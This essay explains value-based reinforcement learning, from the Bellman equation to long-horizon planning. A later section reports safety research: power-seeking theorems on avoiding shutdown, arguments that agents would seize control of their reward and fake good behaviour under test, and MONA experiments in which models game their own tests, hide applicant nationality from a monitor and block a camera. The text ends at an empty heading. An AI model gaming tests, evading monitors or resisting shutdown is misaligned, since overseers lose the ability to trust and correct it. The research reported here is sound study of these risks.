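# Can value-based long-horizon planning scale to open-ended real-world goals?

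## The Bellman equation and how values are learned

Value-based planning is a method for making long series of decisions. The planner estimates how much future reward to expect from each situation, then picks the action with the best prospects. The mathematics comes from dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed and named in the 1950s. AI researchers use the method mainly in reinforcement learning, where programs learn from the rewards that follow their actions.

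The Bellman optimality equation, the central formula in value-based planning, breaks a problem of a thousand linked decisions into a thousand single-decision problems. Programs that use it have beaten the best human players at Go and reached expert level at backgammon and many video games. Researchers disagree about whether the method can work for goals such as running a company or ending an epidemic, where nobody supplies a rulebook, a simulator or a score. Much of the disagreement is about what the equation assumes and the resources needed to solve it.

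### A decision problem with three states

A woman commutes on a bicycle that is sound, worn or broken. Each day's ride earns her 2 points (for the bus fare she saves, say). Riding a sound bicycle leaves it worn, and riding a worn one leaves it broken. When the bicycle is worn, she can instead skip the day's ride and service it, which earns her nothing and makes it sound again. When it is broken, she must repair it, which loses her 5 points and makes it sound the next day.

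This is a small Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states (sound, worn, broken), actions (ride, service, repair), transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action, and rewards, which are the points. In the simple version all the probabilities are 0 or 1. The word "Markov" stands for one condition: the future depends only on the present state and action. It makes no difference to tomorrow whether the bicycle became worn yesterday or last month. If it did make a difference, the date would have to go into the description of the state, so the condition is really a demand on how fully someone has described the situation. (Decision-makers who cannot observe the whole state raise a separate difficulty, which critics of the framework press hard.)

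A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, such as "service the bicycle whenever it is worn". The return is the sum of rewards from some moment t onwards, with later rewards scaled down by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t. Everything after the first term is γ times the return from time t+1, so Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ Gₜ₊₁, which is the identity the theory is built on.

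The value of a state under a policy π, V^π(s), is the expected return from starting in state s and following π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, regardless of π, and following π afterwards. V∗(s) and Q∗(s, a) are the values under the best possible policy.

### The principle of optimality

*The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) explains why we can't find the best policy by listing every possible sequence of decisions and choosing the one with the highest return. Two choices a day for 30 days give 2³⁰ possible sequences, about 1.07 billion. Chance makes the problem worse, because a fixed sequence cannot respond to what happens along the way.

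Bellman argued that the list is so long because it contains more information than anyone needs. A rule that gives the right decision for whatever state one is in is enough to act well today, without knowing what one will do on day 17. From this he drew the principle of optimality: whatever the first state and first decision were, "the remaining decisions must constitute an optimal policy" for the state that results. For example, if a best route from London to Edinburgh passes through York, the part from York to Edinburgh must also be a best route between those two cities. Otherwise, replacing that part with a better one would improve the whole route.

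In modern notation the principle becomes the Bellman optimality equation:

V∗(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) ( R(s, a, s′) + γ V∗(s′) )

On the left stands the value of the present state s. On the right, s′ is a possible next state, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of landing there after action a, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward on the way. The sum over s′ averages over what chance may bring, and maxₐ picks the action with the highest average. The equation for action values moves the maximum inside, to the next decision:

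Q∗(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) ( R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) )

There is one such equation for each state, or for each state-action pair, and the system has exactly one solution if γ is below 1 and the MDP is finite. An agent that knows V∗ can act optimally by looking one step ahead, because V∗ already accounts for everything that happens later. With Q∗, the agent can choose the action with the highest value without knowing what that action will lead to.

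With three states and at most two actions in each, the calculation takes at most 180 evaluations over 30 days, compared with a billion if every sequence were evaluated. In general, the work grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, while the number of policies grows exponentially.

### Value iteration by hand

The equation has V∗ on both sides, so computing the right-hand side requires already knowing V∗. Value iteration instead starts with a guess of 0 for every state, computes the right-hand side using the current guesses, takes the results as new guesses, and repeats. One pass over all the states is called a sweep.

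For the bicycle, with γ = 0.9, each sweep computes new values from the previous sweep's values using three rules. The new value of a sound bicycle is 2 + 0.9 × V(worn). The new value of a worn bicycle is the larger of 2 + 0.9 × V(broken) for riding it and 0 + 0.9 × V(sound) for servicing it. The new value of a broken bicycle is −5 + 0.9 × V(sound).

| Sweep | V(sound) | Worn: ride | Worn: service | V(worn) | V(broken) | Largest error |
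|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 10.53 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | −5.00 | 9.47 |
| 2 | 3.80 | −2.50 | 1.80 | 1.80 | −3.20 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 3.62 | −0.88 | 3.42 | 3.42 | −1.58 | 6.91 |
| 4 | 5.08 | 0.58 | 3.26 | 3.26 | −1.74 | 6.22 |
| Limit | 10.53 | 6.03 | 9.47 | 9.47 | 4.47 | 0 |

After sweep k, the values are the best discounted totals the cyclist can reach in k days. With one day left, she should ride a worn bicycle, because the consequences would come after that day, but with two or more days left she should service it. The second sweep therefore gives the right decision, even though the values are still far from correct. The ranking of actions often stops changing long before the values do.

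When an action can have several outcomes, the only change to the calculation is that it averages the values of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If riding a worn bicycle breaks it one time in four and otherwise leaves it worn, riding scores 2 + 0.9 × (0.75 × 9.47 + 0.25 × 4.47), or 9.40, slightly less than the 9.47 for servicing. If it breaks one time in five, riding scores higher. When the scores are this close, a small error in an estimated value is enough to reverse the choice.

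The guesses converge because each sweep reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. To see why, apply a sweep to any two sets of guesses. The rewards are the same in both, so they cancel in the difference. Neither averaging over next states nor taking the maximum over actions can widen the largest gap between the two sets. The next state's value is multiplied by γ, so the largest gap after the sweep is at most γ times the largest gap before it. A sweep leaves V∗ unchanged, so taking V∗ as one of the two sets gives the bound on the error. The last column of the table shows the error shrinking. Bellman already relied on successive approximation with this kind of geometric convergence, and Flemming (2024), in *Notes on finite MDPs, Bellman equations and policy improvement à la Sutton/Barto*, supplies proofs for the finite case that the standard introductory textbook omits.

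The discount factor γ also determines how much computation is needed. Cutting the error to 1% of its starting size takes k sweeps, where γᵏ ≤ 0.01. That is 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, about 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,603 at γ = 0.999. Each additional 9 in γ multiplies the number of sweeps by roughly ten, and each sweep has to update every state.

Bellman thought it was often wiser to approximate the policy than the values. In what is now called policy iteration, one guesses a policy, calculates its values, switches to any action that looks better by those values, and repeats. The policy never gets worse. If the cyclist starts from "always ride", a worn bicycle is worth −3.25 to her, while servicing it once would be worth −0.83. She switches, and the new policy is already optimal. Policy iteration often needs very few rounds, but each round requires solving a system of equations for the current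 policy.

### How the discount factor sets foresight

The discount factor γ keeps the return finite when a process has no end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The discount factor also determines how far ahead an agent (the person or program that makes the decisions) considers consequences, so 1/(1−γ) is a rough measure of foresight, called the discount horizon.

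For example, suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait for a reward of 10. At γ = 0.9, the larger reward is worth more only if the delay is 21 steps or less, since 10 × 0.9²² is below 1. At γ = 0.99, the limit is 229 steps. Beyond the limit, an agent that maximises its discounted return perfectly will take the 1. More training or computing will not change this, because the preference is part of the problem the agent is solving.

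An agent that acts once a second for 30 days makes about 2.6 million decisions. At γ = 0.999, which is considered farsighted in much practical work, a reward on the last day is discounted on the first day to about 10⁻¹¹²⁶ of its full value. Extending the discount horizon to the full month requires a γ of about 0.9999996, and value iteration would then take some 12 million sweeps to cut its error to 1%. These figures depend on what counts as a step. At one decision an hour, the same month has only 720 decisions, and several proposals for reaching long horizons amount to choosing larger steps. A task that is certain to end can also be solved without discounting (γ = 1), although the shrinking argument above then no longer applies without modification.

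Discounting need not express impatience. One of Bellman's own examples has two gold mines and a delicate digging machine. Used in the first mine, the machine extracts a fixed share of the gold with probability p and otherwise breaks for good; in the second mine it has its own share and its own probability q. If f(x, y) is the best expected haul with x gold left in the first mine and y in the second, then

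f(x, y) = max { p ( r x + f((1−r)x, y) ), q ( s y + f(x, (1−s)y) ) }

where r and s are the shares. No γ appears, but p and q multiply the future exactly as γ would: the chance of still being in business tomorrow does the discounting. The solution turns out to be a rule of thumb. Send the machine wherever the ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss is higher. Bellman added that Karlin and Shapiro had found a counterexample in a more complicated process. A shortcut that spares the planner from looking ahead can therefore be exactly right in one problem and wrong in a near relative.

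### Learning values from experience

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities and the rewards in advance. Most agents do not have these, so they must estimate values from experience, which is a record of states, actions and rewards. Nearly all the methods for doing this move the old estimate a small way towards a target, but they use different targets. The step size α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves.

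Monte Carlo methods wait until the episode is over and use the return that actually followed:

V(s) ← V(s) + α ( G − V(s) )

The Monte Carlo return is unbiased, meaning that its average is the true value of the policy. It is also noisy, because it includes the randomness of every later step. It can be computed only when the episode ends, so it is never available for a process that doesn't end.

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, a name that Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, waits for a single step:

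V(s) ← V(s) + α ( r + γ V(s′) − V(s) )

The target is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The quantity in the brackets, the TD error, is the difference between this target and the current estimate. Using one estimate to update another is called bootstrapping. It avoids the noise of a long sequence of future rewards, but it carries any error in V(s′) into the update. How such errors behave over long chains is one of the main disputes about value-based planning.

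Monte Carlo and TD learning can give different estimates from the same data. Suppose a delivery firm has followed eight parcels. Seven started at its central hub, and six of those arrived on time. The eighth started at a new depot, passed through the hub and arrived late. The Monte Carlo estimate of the chance that the next parcel from the depot will be on time is 0, because the only parcel from there was late. TD learning, run over the data until the estimates settle, gives 0.75, because the depot leads to the hub and six of the eight parcels that passed through the hub were on time. If the hub treats all parcels alike, 0.75 is the better forecast. TD learning in effect combines parts of different journeys, which is the main reason for its efficiency. But this depends on the Markov condition. If the depot handles only bulky parcels that the hub tends to delay, then "at the hub" is not a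 full description of the state, and the results for other parcels are a poor guide to those from the depot.

To choose actions rather than merely predict, the learner needs action values. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, applies the TD idea to the optimality equation for Q:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Because of the maximum, the target is calculated as if the agent will take the best action next, whatever it actually does. Q-learning can so learn about the optimal policy from the behaviour of a different policy, even a poor one, or from a log of someone else's decisions. With a table that has one entry for each state-action pair, it converges to Q∗ with probability 1, provided that the step sizes shrink suitably and every pair keeps recurring indefinitely. To meet the second condition, agents usually explore by taking a random action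 now and then and the best-looking action the rest of the time.

Q-learning assumes the agent will make the best choices later, which can reduce its reward during training if it sometimes acts at random. In a well-known test problem, an agent walks from one end of a cliff to the other and takes a random step one time in ten. Q-learning finds the shortest path, right along the edge, and the agent keeps falling off because of its random steps. Sarsa, a variant whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training.

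Between a single step and the whole episode lies a range of n-step targets. These add up n real rewards and bootstrap only then:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹ rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿ V(sₜ₊ₙ)

The update is still V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α ( Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ − V(sₜ) ). With n = 1 this is TD learning, and with n as long as the episode it is Monte Carlo. A larger n carries information about rewards back to earlier states faster. If an agent happens on a reward after many steps, one-step learning changes only the estimate for the last state before it, and the information then moves back one state per visit, whereas a 10-step target updates ten states at once. The largest error in the expected n-step target is also at most γⁿ times the largest error in V, but the target includes the noise of n random steps. In a standard comparison on a random walk over 19 states, intermediate values of n gave the lowest error over the first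 ten episodes.

### Policy gradients and critics

Choosing the action with the highest Q requires comparing all the actions. That is easy with four moves in a maze. With the voltages of a robot arm or the possible sentences of a reply it is hard, because there are infinitely many options or far too many to list. Policy-gradient methods avoid the comparison. They represent the policy directly, as a function π(a | s) with adjustable parameters θ (theta) that gives the probability of each action, and they adjust θ so that actions with good results become more probable:

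θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely, and the return Gₜ sets how far to move. In its plain form, the method requires only a way to sample actions and a return at the end, and it uses no value function or Bellman equation.

Its weakness is noise. If the cyclist tosses a coin to decide whether to ride or service her bicycle whenever it is worn, riding is worth 0.57 and servicing 3.42. Both values are positive, so each update tends to make whichever she chose more likely. Servicing gains on average because its updates are larger, but it takes many trials for this to become clear.

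The remedy is to subtract a baseline. Any number that does not depend on the action will do, and it leaves the average direction of the update unchanged: the probabilities must sum to 1, so a constant push on all actions cancels out. The natural baseline is the value of the state, which here is 2.00, halfway between the two action values. What remains is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better an action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state. For the worn bicycle, the advantages are +1.42 for servicing and −1.42 for riding. With these as weights, every update makes the policy more likely to choose servicing.

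In practice V and Q are unknown, so a second learned function, the critic, estimates them by the Monte Carlo, TD or n-step rules above, while the policy (the "actor") chooses the actions. The critic only needs to learn V, because if V is accurate, the TD error r + γ V(s′) − V(s) equals the advantage on average, and the learner can use it after each step. If V is wrong, the critic's errors distort the policy's updates. Designers can also leave out the critic, let the policy attempt the same task several times, and use the group's average return as the baseline, but then every action in an attempt gets the same credit or blame.

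Actor-critic systems make it harder to say what counts as value-based. A pure Q-learner computes values whenever it acts. An actor-critic system may use its value function only in training, where the Bellman equation helps shape the policy, and then act from the policy alone. Other systems, such as the strongest Go programs, use a policy to propose moves and a value function to judge the resulting positions.

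### The curse of dimensionality

So far we have assumed that the learner can keep a separate number for each state. A bicycle has three states, but a situation that takes 100 independent yes/no facts to describe has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A computer that updated a billion of them per second would need some 40 trillion years for one sweep. Backgammon, with its 24 points and 30 pieces, has about 10²⁰ states. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality in his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*. With his equation, computation no longer grows exponentially with the length of a sequence, but it still grows exponentially with the number of facts needed to describe a state. This difficulty is inherent in the problems, and it is even worse for a direct search through policies.

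The only way out is to approximate. Instead of a table, the learner keeps a function V(s; w), today nearly always a neural network, with far fewer parameters w than there are states. Each update moves the parameters so as to bring the output closer to the target:

w ← w + α ( target − V(s; w) ) ∇V(s; w)

With a network, one experience changes the estimates for many states at once. This is intended, because an agent in a large world will almost never meet the same state twice and must use what it learned from similar ones. But correcting the estimate for one state can make the estimates for others worse, and the guarantee that Q-learning reaches Q∗ with a table does not extend to networks.

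Approximate values can work well because a learner doesn't need accurate values for every state. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, played at the level of strong experts. It may well have misjudged a large fraction of all legal positions, but those positions did not come up in good play. Learning from experience improves value estimates mainly for the states that occur, so it works well as long as future states resemble those in training.

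Search is a second safeguard against errors in V. A program can search several steps ahead instead of one and apply V only at the end of each line, which reduces the effect of those errors by the same factor γⁿ as before. But search requires a model that gives the consequences of each action. In chess the rules are that model, but elsewhere people have to build one or the program has to learn one.

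### Bounded environments and open-ended goals

In 1954 Bellman listed real-world applications of his theory, including planning production lines, scheduling patients at a clinic and long-term investment programmes for universities. In every case, he assumed a set of variables that describe the state and what he called "some preassigned criterion" for comparing policies. Both are available in a bounded environment but not for an open-ended goal.

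Chess is bounded in the ways that matter here. The complete state is the position on the board plus a few facts about earlier moves. The rules fix the legal moves and their results, so a computer can easily play millions of games against itself. Each game ends, and the final position determines who won. To get a strong player, a designer can reward only wins, without specifying how to achieve them.

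An open-ended goal is one pursued in the real world without a fixed end point, a complete list of states or an automatic score. Running a good bicycle repair shop is an example. The state includes the stock and the bank balance, but also the mood of the mechanics, a rival's plans and a change in the law that nobody has yet proposed. No simulator reproduces the town, and the owner cannot fail a million times in the real one to learn what works. There is also no direct measure of whether the shop is good. Monthly profit is easy to measure, but an agent that maximised it might do unsafe brake repairs to save money, much as a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might capture them and lose the game.

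A long task is not necessarily open-ended. A video game that runs for millions of steps is still bounded, because a program defines its states and a counter shows the score. A letter meant to reconcile two estranged brothers takes an hour to write but has no defined states or score. Many practical problems lie in between. Cooling a data centre never ends, but its sensors capture most of what matters and the electricity bill provides a fair score. In software development, automatic tests check part of what the customer wants.

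Each of these gaps affects a different part of the equation. Without a complete state, V(s′) may lump together situations with different futures, as with the parcels. Without a simulator, P has to be learned from scarce and sometimes irreversible experience. The lack of an end point pushes γ towards 1, which slows value iteration, and it also means that Monte Carlo returns are never complete. The lack of a score is a different kind of problem because it leaves R undefined. Many reinforcement learning researchers accept the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Even if they are right, someone still has to produce that signal for the goal in question, because the Bellman equation does not supply it.

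## Why planning over long horizons matters for capable agents

People who run businesses or laboratories have to give things up now for benefits that come years later. They invest money, and they pay for tests before they can use the results. Avoiding an irreversible mistake also often means turning down an attractive offer.

### Wheat, apples and topsoil

A farmer can plant her one field with wheat or apple trees. Wheat earns her 3 points a year, starting this year. Apple trees lose her 5 points when she plants them this year, yield nothing for five years, and then earn 8 points a year forever. With a discount factor γ, wheat is worth 3/(1−γ) and an orchard is worth −5 + 8γ⁵/(1−γ).

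The farmer has a 50% chance of having soil that suits apples. If it doesn't, the trees will die before they fruit, and she will go back to wheat in the sixth year. She can pay 2 points for a soil test and get the result before she has to plant. A builder also offers her 20 points for the topsoil, but if she sells it, nothing will ever grow there again.

| Choice | Value at γ = 0.8 | Value at γ = 0.9 |
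|---|---|---|
| Wheat every year | 15.00 | 30.00 |
| Apples, if the soil is certainly good | 8.11 | 42.24 |
| Apples, without a test | 4.01 | 27.48 |
| Soil test, then the better crop | 13.00 | 34.12 |
| Sell the topsoil | 20.00 | 20.00 |

With γ = 0.8, a discount horizon of five years, she sells the topsoil. With γ = 0.9, a horizon of ten years, she refuses the builder and tests the soil. The test is worth losing 2 points only because the result might change what she grows. At γ = 0.8 she would grow wheat even in perfect apple soil, so she would lose the 2 points without changing her decision.

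Both farmers maximised their discounted return without error. Ten years later, the short-sighted farmer has 20 points and a dead field. The far-sighted farmer has 33 points if the soil was good and 28 if it was poor, and her field still produces a crop.

### Diminishing returns to foresight

The farmer's calculation assumes that apples will sell for the same price in thirty years. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that the real world is too chaotic for elaborate long-range plans to be worthwhile. Forecasting errors grow the further ahead one looks, until a sophisticated model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. For example, heavy computation improves weather forecasts days to weeks ahead but adds little beyond that. Barak and Edelman expect the same of company strategy and politics.

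Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals, whose results people can judge on their own merits, from long-term goals, whose results nobody can judge with confidence until someone has carried out the strategy. Designing a bridge or winning a chess game is short-term in this sense, while maximising a company's market value over a decade is long-term. They accept that AI may far surpass people at short-term goals. But a long-term AI system would then have to compete with people assisted by short-term AI systems, such as a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over such a firm.

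As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite test scores from Swedish army entrance examinations. Men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman say that if processing information quickly were the key to long-range leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers.

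This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the same data, the average score of chief executives rises with the size of the company, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7, so ability may matter at the top after all. Boards also choose people for their contacts and their manner. And we can't infer much from scores within the human range about a system far outside it.

One reader commented under the essay that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that gives it a decisive advantage, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. Others replied that a small lead in forecasting can be enough in a conflict. For example, an army that can predict the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may win the battle.

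These are good objections to the claim that no AI system could dominate its rivals. They are weaker objections to the claim about forecasting, which seems right for many questions. But much of the benefit of foresight doesn't depend on detailed forecasts. The farmer can't know the weather on a given day in ten years, but she knows that apple trees take years to fruit and that topsoil doesn't come back. People can use such knowledge too, so Barak and Edelman may be right that AI would gain no great advantage from it. An agent would still need a long horizon to act on it. It is still unclear how large the advantage is over years, since even the time horizons that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, measures are only hours long.

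Barak and Edelman also expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and they think such training is unlikely to produce long-term goals. They imagine an AI programmer that writes the tests for its own future work and could accept a low score for a faulty test now to get easy scores later. They consider this worry unfounded if training rewards each task separately. A reply on the Alignment Forum copy of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* describes how a long-term goal could survive training on short-term objectives. A system that happened to acquire such a goal during training would have a reason to score well on those objectives, so that further training would not change the goal. The reply shows that this is possible, but not how likely training is to produce such a goal in the first place.

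### Most goals favour staying switched on

Safety researchers worry about what an agent with a long horizon might do to protect its future rewards. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell and others have argued that almost any long-range goal gives an agent reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Some AI researchers, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, have objected that this attributes human drives to machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, recast the claim as a mathematical one about MDPs that assumes nothing about drives.

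They hold the states, actions and transitions fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. If it goes left, it shuts down permanently. If it goes right, it enters a corridor and chooses one of three rooms to stay in forever. Shutdown, the corridor and each room have their own reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1.

With γ = 0, the robot compares only shutdown with the corridor, so each direction is best half the time. With a higher γ, the rooms count as well. Multiplying both returns by 1−γ, the comparison is between the shutdown reward and (1−γ) times the corridor reward plus γ times the reward of the best room. The best of three random rewards averages 3/4, and the corridor averages 1/2. The probability that going right is better comes to

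(1−γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4

The robot avoids shutdown under 50% of reward functions at γ = 0, 72.5% at γ = 0.9 and close to 75% as γ approaches 1. With a thousand rooms, the limit is 99.9%. None of the reward functions contains a term for survival. The robot usually avoids shutdown because more of the places that could give it a high reward are elsewhere.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average optimal value an agent can get from it across many reward functions, leaving out the reward for already being there:

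POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × average over R of ( V∗(s) − R(s) )

In the example, shutdown has a power of 1/2 and the corridor has a power of 3/4.

The general proofs don't require random rewards. If a reward function gives shutdown the highest reward, swapping that reward with the reward of one of the rooms makes the room best, so every reward function that favours shutdown has at least one counterpart that favours a room. If shutdown and the three rooms have four different rewards, those rewards can be assigned in 24 ways, and 18 of them give a room the highest reward. Turner and colleagues mean a count of this kind when they write that "most" reward functions favour an action.

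One of their results holds for every γ from 0 to 1. It requires the possible futures after one action to include an exact copy of the possible futures after the other, with states relabelled. The robot's fork fails this condition because nothing on the left corresponds to the corridor. A second result covers the fork and many other environments by comparing only where the agent can end up in the long run. But it applies only when γ = 1, which here means the agent maximises its average reward over unlimited time. Such an agent tends to avoid any single state it can't leave, including shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, avoiding the ghosts is optimal for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score. For γ slightly below 1, Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

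The results assume a finite, fully observable MDP and an optimal policy. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems rarely meet either condition, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. A more serious objection is that designers don't choose reward functions at random, so the few they use might not favour avoiding shutdown even if most reward functions do. Turner and colleagues reply that these exceptions may be hard to find.

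Gaining power isn't always the best route to a goal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes a small environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3. The first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest the extra power is a detour. The theorems give a reason to be suspicious of far-sighted agents, but they can't establish how likely a particular agent is to resist shutdown.

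### Long-term planning agents and regulation

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt and colleagues consider an agent trained by reinforcement learning, whose trainers can withhold its reward. They argue that if the agent maximises its total reward over a long period, it has an incentive to remove the trainers from the process when it gets the chance. Gaining control over the reward takes effort, but the agent then benefits for years. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes has much less to gain.

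Cohen and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, extend the argument to long-term planning agents in general. They think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents. An agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it ends, and testing the agent with a real opportunity to take control would be reckless.

Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also call for mandatory reporting, so that regulators can find out who is close to building such an agent.

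The argument assumes that training produces an agent that pursues future reward. Training might instead produce habits that earned reward in the past, and an agent with such habits needn't care who controls the reward later. The proposal also requires regulators to decide what counts as "sufficiently capable" before anyone has built such an agent. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, suggests basing the rules on the length of the action sequences an agent carries out autonomously, rather than on the computing power used to train it.

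If Barak and Edelman are right in the dispute about foresight, society would lose little by banning long-term planning agents. Otherwise, a ban would give up large benefits, and companies and governments would have strong reasons to evade it.

### Foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to get some of the benefits of foresight without training an agent to maximise future reward. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Their target is multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high return through a series of actions that its designers would not want. (The wider problem of exploited rewards belongs to the case against the Bellman framework.)

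An ordinary reinforcement learning agent learns to choose actions that maximise r + γV(s′). MONA removes the second term and adds an approval score, A:

choose the action a that maximises r(s, a) + A(s, a)

The overseer sets A by judging how useful the action will be later, without seeing its actual consequences. The agent learns from this sum alone, as if γ were 0, so later rewards never reinforce earlier actions. It can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, as long as the overseer can see why they are worth taking.

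If A equalled the expected value of the next state under an optimal policy, MONA would find an optimal policy, because the immediate reward plus A would be the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. If A came from the value function of a human expert's policy, the resulting policy would be at least as good as the expert's, because this is one round of policy iteration. MONA can therefore surpass the person whose judgement it relies on, though real overseers don't have exact value functions.

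In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on programming problems much like the case Barak and Edelman had imagined. The model wrote ten tests, then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not coverage. After about 500 training steps, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning had begun to cheat. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA, which rewards one step at a time, sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on separate, reliable tests. Barak and Edelman's reasoning held up under this kind of training, but developers have to choose to use it.

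The second experiment used invented loan applications. The model first summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. It earned 1 point for a correct decision and lost 1 for a wrong one. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A fair decision-maker could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

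The MONA model reached roughly 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. The ordinary model had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, its summary described the debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", the summary described the same figures as leaving very little disposable income.

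MONA stopped working in the loan task when approval depended on outcomes. Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval score. The model in training learned to write summaries that swayed the fixed copy, and nationality again affected the decisions.

The third experiment used a 4×4 grid with two boxes, where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The agent was meant to push in one box, but it could block the camera with a box and then push in both. It became more likely to do this as the researchers increased the number of steps it optimised over. It also needed to optimise over more steps to do the task at all when they made the approval scores less accurate. An agent that always blocked the camera stopped doing so after training with MONA.

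These tests are small, and the language-model experiments had only two steps per episode. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing a program that contains the expected test answers, and an agent may still try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

MONA also reduces what an agent can achieve. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such discoveries difficult or impossible, and they don't recommend it for current systems because people can still mostly detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. Giving up such discoveries makes more sense if the reward is unreliable, because a strategy that people can't understand may then be a clever way to cheat.

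*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) followed up the grid experiment. In the original team's published data for neural-network agents, ordinary reinforcement learning led to reward hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and exact approval scores, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. Heath replaced the exact scores with scores from a simple learned model, which is closer to what a real overseer could provide. His best agent never reward hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9% of the time.

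Heath works alone, and he ran most of his configurations only once. He also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so longer training could make it competent or bring the cheating back.

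## The case that value learning from experience can reach open-ended goals

An agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned Move 37, because no overseer would have approved it. Richard Sutton, who introduced TD learning, and David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, want machines to make such discoveries in science and medicine too. They think an agent can do this if it learns values from its own experience, but will struggle to get far beyond what people already know if it learns mainly from human knowledge.

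### Reward and the abilities it demands

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that intelligence consists of the abilities an agent needs to get reward in a complicated world. Suppose a squirrel's only reward is food. To eat all year, it must tell good nuts from bad ones, climb, remember where it buried its stores and keep other squirrels away from them. Nobody has to reward memory separately, because a squirrel without it would go hungry in winter. Similarly, a kitchen robot whose only reward is a clean kitchen has to recognise dirt and handle glass, and it will do better if it can persuade the family to rinse their plates.

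Silver and colleagues hypothesise that a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment could reach general intelligence by maximising a simple reward. They give no guarantee about how much experience the learner would need.

Herbert Roitblat objected in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that *Reward is enough* offers no specific evidence and only repeats that observed behaviour is consistent with maximising reward. This is a fair criticism of the squirrel example, since squirrels inherit much of their ability from evolution. *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that reward maximisation is not enough to explain abilities such as perception, language and imitation. But reward could still be a good way to train a machine, even if it is a poor explanation of how animals got their abilities. What machines have learned from reward so far, and under what conditions,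 is better evidence.

### Human knowledge as a ceiling

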